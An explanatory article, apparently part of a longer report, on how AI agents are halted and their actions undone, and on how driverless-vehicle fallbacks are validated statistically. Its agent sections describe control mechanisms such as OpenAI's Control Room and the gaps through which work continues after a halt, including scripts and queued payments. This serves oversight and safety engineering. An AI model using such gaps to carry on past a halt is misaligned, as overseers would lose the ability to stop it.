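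These operations can conflict. Revoking the agent's access to the payment service prevents more refunds, but it also prevents the agent from cancelling pending ones. Whoever takes over needs separate access and a log that shows which actions succeeded, which failed and which are uncertain.

### Holding back what cannot be undone

Many agent systems save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's working state. Restoring one rewinds the agent's memory but not the outside world. If the shop restored a checkpoint from before the 80th refund, the agent would have no memory of sending that refund and might send it again.

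*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) instead puts a control program between the agent and its tools. The program groups actions that belong together and treats each according to whether it can be undone. Reversible actions, such as cancellable hotel bookings, go ahead at once. Irreversible ones, such as emails, wait until the whole group is ready. If the group fails, the program discards the waiting emails and cancels the bookings, starting with those that depend on others.

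The researchers tested this with 500 messages that should never have gone out, because the work behind them had failed or been abandoned:

| Method | Unwanted messages sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensate after a failure | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and retry | 200 |
| Hold messages until the group is ready (Atomix) | 0 |
| Atomix with the messages misclassified | 300 |

Every method in the comparison also delivered all 500 messages in a matching test where sending was correct, so Atomix did not score zero by blocking everything. Two other methods that held messages back also scored zero, but they needed more custom code for each tool. The last row shows how much the result depends on someone classifying each action correctly.

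Holding messages back made less difference to ordinary recovery. In simulated retail tasks where each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, agents using Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly (57%), and agents that restored checkpoints finished 16 (53%). Agents using the other six methods finished between 0% and 7%. The fault rate was deliberately set far higher than one would expect in service, as a stress test.

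With a system like this, the shop's agent could prepare all 200 refunds and send none until the record move was complete and an employee had checked the list. A halt before then would leave no refunds to recover. But the control program does not judge whether a refund is going to the right person. It also has to send the payments one after another, so a failure partway through would leave some sent and some not. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that no program outside the payment services can make several such actions all-or-nothing unless the services support it. The shop could limit the damage by releasing ten refunds at a time and checking each batch, which would put £400 at risk at a time instead of £8,000.

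### Who plans the undoing

Compensation comes from 1980s database research, which split long transactions into smaller ones, each paired with an action that offsets it. Researchers have recently adapted this pattern, called a saga, to AI agents. *SagaLLM* (2025) keeps a graph of which operations depend on which, and uses it to order the compensating actions after a failure. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM writes those actions when it plans the task, while another system, STRATUS, has a separate "Undo Agent" that keeps a list of executed actions and reverses them.

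*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes SagaLLM because parts of it depend on prompts to a language model, which may hallucinate. This is the usual argument for a simple, trusted backup policy. For example, if a model has refunded the wrong customers, the shop has little reason to trust its plan to recover the money.

Compensation can also fail partway. When it does, the design for repairing online services in *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) logs the failure instead of trying to compensate for it, and alerts the operators as the last fallback. The design also excludes irreversible actions from its standard set of repairs.

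### Thirty-five seconds

In November 2026, OpenAI described a central system for stopping the jobs that run models across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a job's model output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the software that runs a model checks whether a job still has permission each time the job requests more output. After a halt order, the software refuses the next request. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. If Control Room itself fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service is restored.

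The 35 seconds cover only the model's output. If the shop's agent requested a refund every five seconds, it could send seven more in that time. If it had already started a script to send the remaining 119, the script could finish after the halt because it would need no further output from the model. Queued emails and scheduled payments could also still go out, and programs on other companies' computers could keep running. How much this matters depends on which outside systems a job can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, as the safeguard for models during research. A job confined to a sandbox has few outside effects to clean up.

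The 35-second figure also excludes the time taken to raise and review an alert. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had up to 30 more minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and were otherwise expected to pause the job. If both steps took the full time, the 35 seconds would be about 1% of the total. Control Room can shorten this process because, according to 凤凰网, the monitors can now pause a job directly when the risk is high enough.

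Control Room covers research jobs, starting with those that use OpenAI's most advanced models. The company has separate arrangements for shutting down the models it offers to customers, so the 35-second figure doesn't apply to a shop's refund agent.

### Limits set before the agent starts

Permissions can limit the damage however long a halt takes. If the shop's payment service capped the agent's refunds at £500 a day, the agent could send only 12 refunds of £40 each day, even if nobody noticed the mistake.

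Government guidance published in 2026 relies heavily on such limits. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its foreign partner agencies, tells organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. In a summary, ASD (2026) advises them to introduce agents gradually, confine them to low-risk tasks and control their privileges strictly. In January, Singapore issued its own framework, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls the first comprehensive guide for companies deploying agents. IMDA, which wrote the framework, recommends requiring human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions.

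*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) turns a similar idea into rules that software can enforce. It classifies actions as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable. A rule that permits an agent to make an external change must also specify how to compensate for that change, and non-compensable actions need explicit permission. The shop's refunds would probably count as partially compensable.

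Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have some human involvement. About 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. If such actions were spread at random, an agent making 100 calls would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. Anthropic's own model classified each call in isolation, so the results would miss harm that builds up over a series of reversible steps.

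Anthropic also found that people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code, differently as they gain experience. New users let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting works well for code because a programmer can restore the previous version of a file, but it works badly for refunds because the money may be gone before anyone interrupts.

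### Is an agent easier to stop than a car?

Reaching a safe state is arguably easier for a software agent than for a car because computation has no momentum. A moving car needs time and clear road to stop, whereas an operator can freeze a program between two instructions, copy its memory, examine the copy and resume the program a week later. Losing power also stops a program but leaves a car rolling. Control Room can therefore refuse every request when it fails, a default that would be dangerous for a car's brakes and steering.

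The opposing case is that engineers can calculate when a car must brake because they know roughly how it moves and agree that a collision is a failure, whereas for an agent with access to email and payments, nobody has an equation that predicts how customers, staff and other programs will respond, and there is no agreed list of harmful outcomes. Nobody can therefore calculate a backward reachable set or work out how late a halt could still prevent harm. Deleting a name from a waiting list can do harm, yet it looks much like correcting a spelling mistake in the same database. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly treats a full safety case as a long-term aim, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

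The first argument is convincing for the process and the second for its effects. Inside a sandbox or a database transaction, designers know what a halt will leave behind because they wrote the rules. They have no such assurance when an agent has open access to other people's systems, where even a reversible action can do harm before anyone reverses it. Several agents working at once make this worse. If one agent moves records and a second then sends invoices based on them, undoing the move could leave the invoices pointing to records that no longer exist.

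Some agents also do work that has to continue. Anthropic's sample included agents that monitored computer systems and alerted staff to urgent messages. If the operator stops such an agent, nobody is alerted to the next urgent message, even if the agent left no unfinished transactions or money in transit. So before stopping the agent, the operator needs a person or a simpler program ready to take over.

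## How to show that a fallback works

A fallback may go unused for years, so the people who depend on it get few chances to find out whether it works. Kodiak AI, which develops driverless trucks, says this is a challenge in validating its fallbacks.

Engineers can use proofs, tests and field data to show that a fallback works. A proof covers every case in its model, but it applies to the real system only if the model is accurate. A test can use the real brakes and software, but it covers only the cases that someone tried. Field data come from real emergencies, in the proportions in which they occur, but they accumulate slowly. Suppose each car needs its fallback once in every 10,000 hours of driving, on average. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would record about one such event a day. Collecting 3,000 would take about eight years, and the company would replace the software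 many times in that period.

### A rating for the handover

Shinde and colleagues propose a way to organise this evidence for driverless vehicles. They rate the vehicle's Transferability instead of a driver's ability to avoid harm, which ISO 26262 rates. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to pass control from the main driving system to a fallback and reach a safe condition before the hazard deadline, without creating new hazards. They present it as a supplement to the standard's controllability classes, which would stay in force.

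Under this scheme, a success rate is not evidence unless the developer also states the conditions behind it. The record has eleven entries, shown here with invented values:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Slice of the ODD | Motorway, dry, daylight |
| Kind of fault | Loss of the main computer |
| Scene when the fault occurs | Middle lane, moderate traffic |
| Type of manoeuvre | Pull over to the shoulder |
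| Time limit | 20 s |
| Time to detect the fault | 0.2 s |
| Time to start the fallback | 0.3 s |
| Time to reach the safe condition | 16 s |
| Where the vehicle stopped | Shoulder |
| Estimated success rate | 99.7% (298 of 299 trials) |
| Confidence interval | At least 98.4%, with 95% confidence |

With this record, another engineer can repeat the test or dispute it. The results then place the fallback in one of four classes:

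| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T0 | Seamless, fully redundant handover that consistently reaches the safe condition in time |
| T1 | Usually succeeds in time, with minor limits, for example by reaching the shoulder |
| T2 | Succeeds only under some conditions, or may manage only a stop in lane |
| T3 | No workable fallback, or one that is often too late or stops somewhere too dangerous |

The class depends on the lower confidence bound, which is the lowest success rate that the results support at a chosen level of confidence. At 95% confidence, ten successes in ten trials support a success rate of at least 74%, while 299 successes in 299 trials support at least 99%.

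Shinde and colleagues also compare the class that the design should achieve with the class that the evidence supports:

gap = achievable class − designed class

Suppose a truck's redundant computers and brakes justify a claim of T1, but roadworks have closed the shoulder and tests there support only T2. The gap is 1, so the developer must qualify the claim, test further or restrict the ODD. A gap of 2 or more makes the claim invalid for those conditions unless the design or the ODD changes. Too few tests can also produce a gap, because a small sample gives a low confidence bound however good the fallback is. Shinde and colleagues expect such gaps early in a test programme.

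The paper proposes the scheme but doesn't test it on any vehicle. It also leaves the numerical thresholds for each class to later calibration, so two companies with identical results could claim different classes. Nobody has yet shown that independent assessors would agree on a class, or that vehicles in better classes crash less often.

### How many successes are enough

The calculation that gave 29 and 299 test drivers for ISO 26262's thresholds also works for fallbacks. To support a success rate of at least R with 95% confidence, a tester needs n independent trials without a failure, where Rⁿ is no more than 0.05:

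n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(R)

Engineers call such a series of independent tests without failure a success run, the subject of *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997). A tester can also plan from the start to allow one failure, at the price of a longer series:

| Success rate to show | Trials, no failures | Trials, one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

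*Sample size required for no failures*, part of the manual for the statistics program reliability, also gives the figure of 2,995. According to the manual, the tester cannot make the claim if even one failure occurs during such a test.

Even 99% is a modest target, since it would allow three or four failed fallbacks a year in the fleet with one real demand a day. The trial results also apply only to the conditions tested. To show 99% for 20 kinds of fault in each of ten parts of the ODD, a developer needs 200 × 299 = 59,800 successes.

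### Four hundred runs in four scenes

A computer can run that many simulations quickly, but the formula requires independent trials from the conditions in which the fallback will operate. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) reports 400 simulations of a driver-assistance system with faults in its neural network, but these cover only 20 combinations of four driving scenarios and five types of fault. The simulations were repeated 20 times for each combination to allow for random variation in the simulator.

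That study's design suits its purpose, which was to find faults that cause hazards. But suppose a developer tested a fallback in the same way and it passed all 400 runs. If the runs were independent, they would support a success rate of more than 99%. If the 20 repeats of each combination always had the same outcome, however, the developer would effectively have only 20 trials, which would support a success rate of 86%. Those trials would also cover only four scenes, and more repeats would not show how the fallback performs in any other scene.

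Field data have the same weakness, because a fleet may drive the same routes in the same weather for months. A fallback that works on dry roads but fails on ice can go all summer without a failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied this problem for a monitor that decides whether a car's main controller or its fallback should drive. They calculated the lowest confidence in the monitor that was consistent with an assessor's earlier evidence and a record without failures.

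When the assessor had some doubt that the monitor's decisions were independent, a longer perfect record at first raised this worst-case confidence and then lowered it towards zero. It fell because even a good monitor is expected to fail occasionally, so persistent easy conditions explain a long enough perfect record better than reliability does.

This is a worst case, and the doubt sometimes matters less. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that assuming that tests are independent can have little or no effect on an assessment, but can also make it dangerously optimistic. A tester can reduce the problem by varying the road, weather, traffic and fault from one trial to the next, and by counting distinct scenes instead of runs.

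### One cause, two failures

Redundancy can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed if the redundant parts fail independently. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example. The framework supported the regulatory approval of BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

In the example, a camera, a lidar and a radar each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. Over 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. Allowing for the limited data, Werling and colleagues estimate the miss rates at 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is

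p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

or 11 in a million. A tester who treated the whole system as a black box would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as many encounters. Werling and colleagues chose their figures to explain the method, so they don't describe the real car's performance.

The saving disappears if the sensors share a weakness. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, some condition hides the pedestrian from two sensors at once. The system's failure rate would then rise from 11 to about 111 in a million. Yet there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 recorded encounters includes that condition, so the developer could have the same data and underestimate the failure rate tenfold.

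When one condition makes several systems fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Werling and colleagues describe one that affects radar and lidar, both of which can have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from its background. Another can make a fallback fail. A car loses control of its steering, detects this and brakes to a stop, but the slippery road that caused the steering problem also lengthens the braking distance. The steering and braking systems could both pass every test on a dry track and still fail together on a slippery road.

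Networks with different designs can still make many of the same errors. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained image-recognition networks with different data, architectures and starting weights, but the networks' errors still had a correlation of about 0.6. Two networks that are each wrong 1% of the time would both be wrong in 0.01% of cases if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.6, both would be wrong in about 0.6% of cases, or 60 times as often. The images came from small academic datasets, so the correlation in a car could be higher or lower. Training the networks to make independent errors removed the correlation but made each network less accurate.

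Werling and colleagues reduce shared errors by training the channels on separately collected data, and they include the remaining shared causes in their risk calculation. Engineers find these causes by varying factors such as speed and rain on a test track and measuring the effect on each sensor. Even a weak factor belongs in the calculation if it affects several sensors at once.

### Causing faults on purpose

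Real emergencies are scarce, so testers use fault injection, which means causing faults deliberately. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) specifies each fault by its type, the condition that triggers it, its duration, its severity and the hazard it should lead to. For example, a tester might blank a truck's forward lidar for five seconds as the truck enters a bend. The framework injects faulty route commands and checks whether a monitor detects them while the vehicle can still recover.

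Possenti, Cianca and colleagues released a toolkit with 94 fault routines in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Of these, 41 are for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar, and each has four levels of severity. The toolkit labels every altered frame, so a tester can measure how long a monitor takes to detect the fault. Their classification includes faults that make each other worse, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture. They demonstrated the toolkit on recorded drives, which can test detection but not the manoeuvre that should follow, because the car's motion in a recording is fixed.

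Testing the whole response requires a simulator, a rig with the real computers, or a vehicle. Preparing rig tests by hand takes an estimated 12 hours for each type of fault. *FaultGene* (2026) uses a language model to cut this to ten minutes. Kodiak AI triggers fallbacks on a test track, including on curves and near objects.

Some developers also inject faults on public roads. Aurora's *Capability spotlight fault management* describes a test in which a driverless truck looks for a wide enough shoulder, pulls over and stops. An operator on board then drives it back onto the highway. Aurora's trucks complete dozens of these tests a day. At 36 a day, a company would complete 2,995 tests in about 12 weeks. But a count of completed tests does not give a success rate, and tests on the same highway in the same weather are not independent.

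The results also depend on which faults the tester chooses. The bit-flip study searched for the faults that would distort the car's planned path most. This kind of search finds weaknesses quickly but exaggerates how often ordinary faults would cause trouble. A tester who only unplugs sensors, on the other hand, will probably overestimate how well the fallback works. To estimate performance in service, an engineer has to weight each result by how often that fault occurs. If a fallback handles 99.9% of unplugged sensors but only 90% of those that slowly lose calibration, and the two faults are equally common, its success rate across both is about 95%.

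### Building the safety case

The safety case that UN Regulation 185 requires combines these results. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) explains that UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets criteria for deciding whether a safety case is acceptable. The standard doesn't prescribe a design.

According to Aurora's *Welcome to safety case 101*, an operator on board can take over after a sensor failure and stop the truck. Without an operator, the company's safety case must include evidence that the truck itself responds safely to sensor, system and mechanical failures.

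Suppose the case has to show that a truck will reach the shoulder after its main computer fails. The truck has to detect the failure, switch to the backup computer, find a free stretch of shoulder and steer there. If each step fails in at most 0.1% of cases, the whole response fails in at most 0.4%, the sum of the four probabilities. This limit holds even if the steps share causes of failure. Multiplying the probabilities, as in the estimate for BMW's three sensors, is valid only if the failures are independent.

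The uncertainty in the four limits also adds up. If the developer establishes each limit with 95% confidence, the confidence that all four hold is only guaranteed to be at least 80%. Raising that guarantee to 95% requires 98.75% confidence in each limit, which takes 4,380 trials per step without a failure instead of 2,995.

### Where proof saves testing

As with aircraft, the case for formal guarantees is strongest when the required reliability is too high to show by testing. Supporting a failure rate of one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure.

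Those who favour empirical evidence reply that only measurement can show whether the model behind a proof is right, as the false certificate on the slick road illustrates. Also, no equation defines what a pedestrian looks like, so developers have no complete specification against which to verify the part of the system that recognises pedestrians.

Proof and testing work best together. A proof can show that a car will always stop in time if a few assumptions hold, such as that its brakes can slow it at 4 m/s² and its sensors detect an obstacle at 150 metres. Testing those assumptions on many roads is far easier than testing every traffic situation, and the car can keep checking some of them as it drives.

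Proof can also reduce the number of trials. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) treats verification as a reason for initial confidence that a system has no dangerous faults. That confidence should come from experience, meaning the share of similarly verified systems that turned out to be free of such faults. Suppose the share is 90%, and assume the worst about the other 10%, which is that they fail just over 1% of the time and so are hard to expose. After n successes, the probability that the system is one of the faulty ones is

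0.1 × 0.99ⁿ ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)

This falls below 5% after 75 trials, whereas a tester without the proof needs 299. If only half of similarly verified systems had been free of faults, the tester would need 293 trials even with the proof. A proof therefore saves much testing only if proofs of that kind have a good record, and driverless vehicles are too new for such proofs to have a long one.

Field data can also remain partly useful when conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered a car that had driven in a city through autumn and winter without failure and would next drive there in spring and summer. They assumed 90% confidence that the new season was no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace about 120 summer ones. The method does not yet cover software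 updates.

### Scenes that nobody modelled

Combining proof and testing helps least with unusual scenes. Engineers still rely mainly on tests for these scenes, a contrast with physical hazards that Zheng and colleagues call a "Verification Gap". Researchers can prove some things about perception, for example that a network will still recognise a traffic sign if no pixel changes by more than a set amount. But such a proof does not cover a sign half hidden by snow, and nobody can set a limit on how unusual a scene may be.

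Tests cover only the unusual situations that someone imagined or a fleet has already encountered. A developer can estimate how often new types of situation will occur, using a method that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed. The share of records that belong to a type seen only once is roughly the probability that the next record will be of a new type. If a fleet has recorded 10,000 fallback demands and 50 of them were of types seen only once, the next demand has about a 1 in 200 chance of being a new type. This estimate assumes that conditions stay the same and that the records have been sorted into sensible types, and it doesn't show whether the fallback will work in the new cases.
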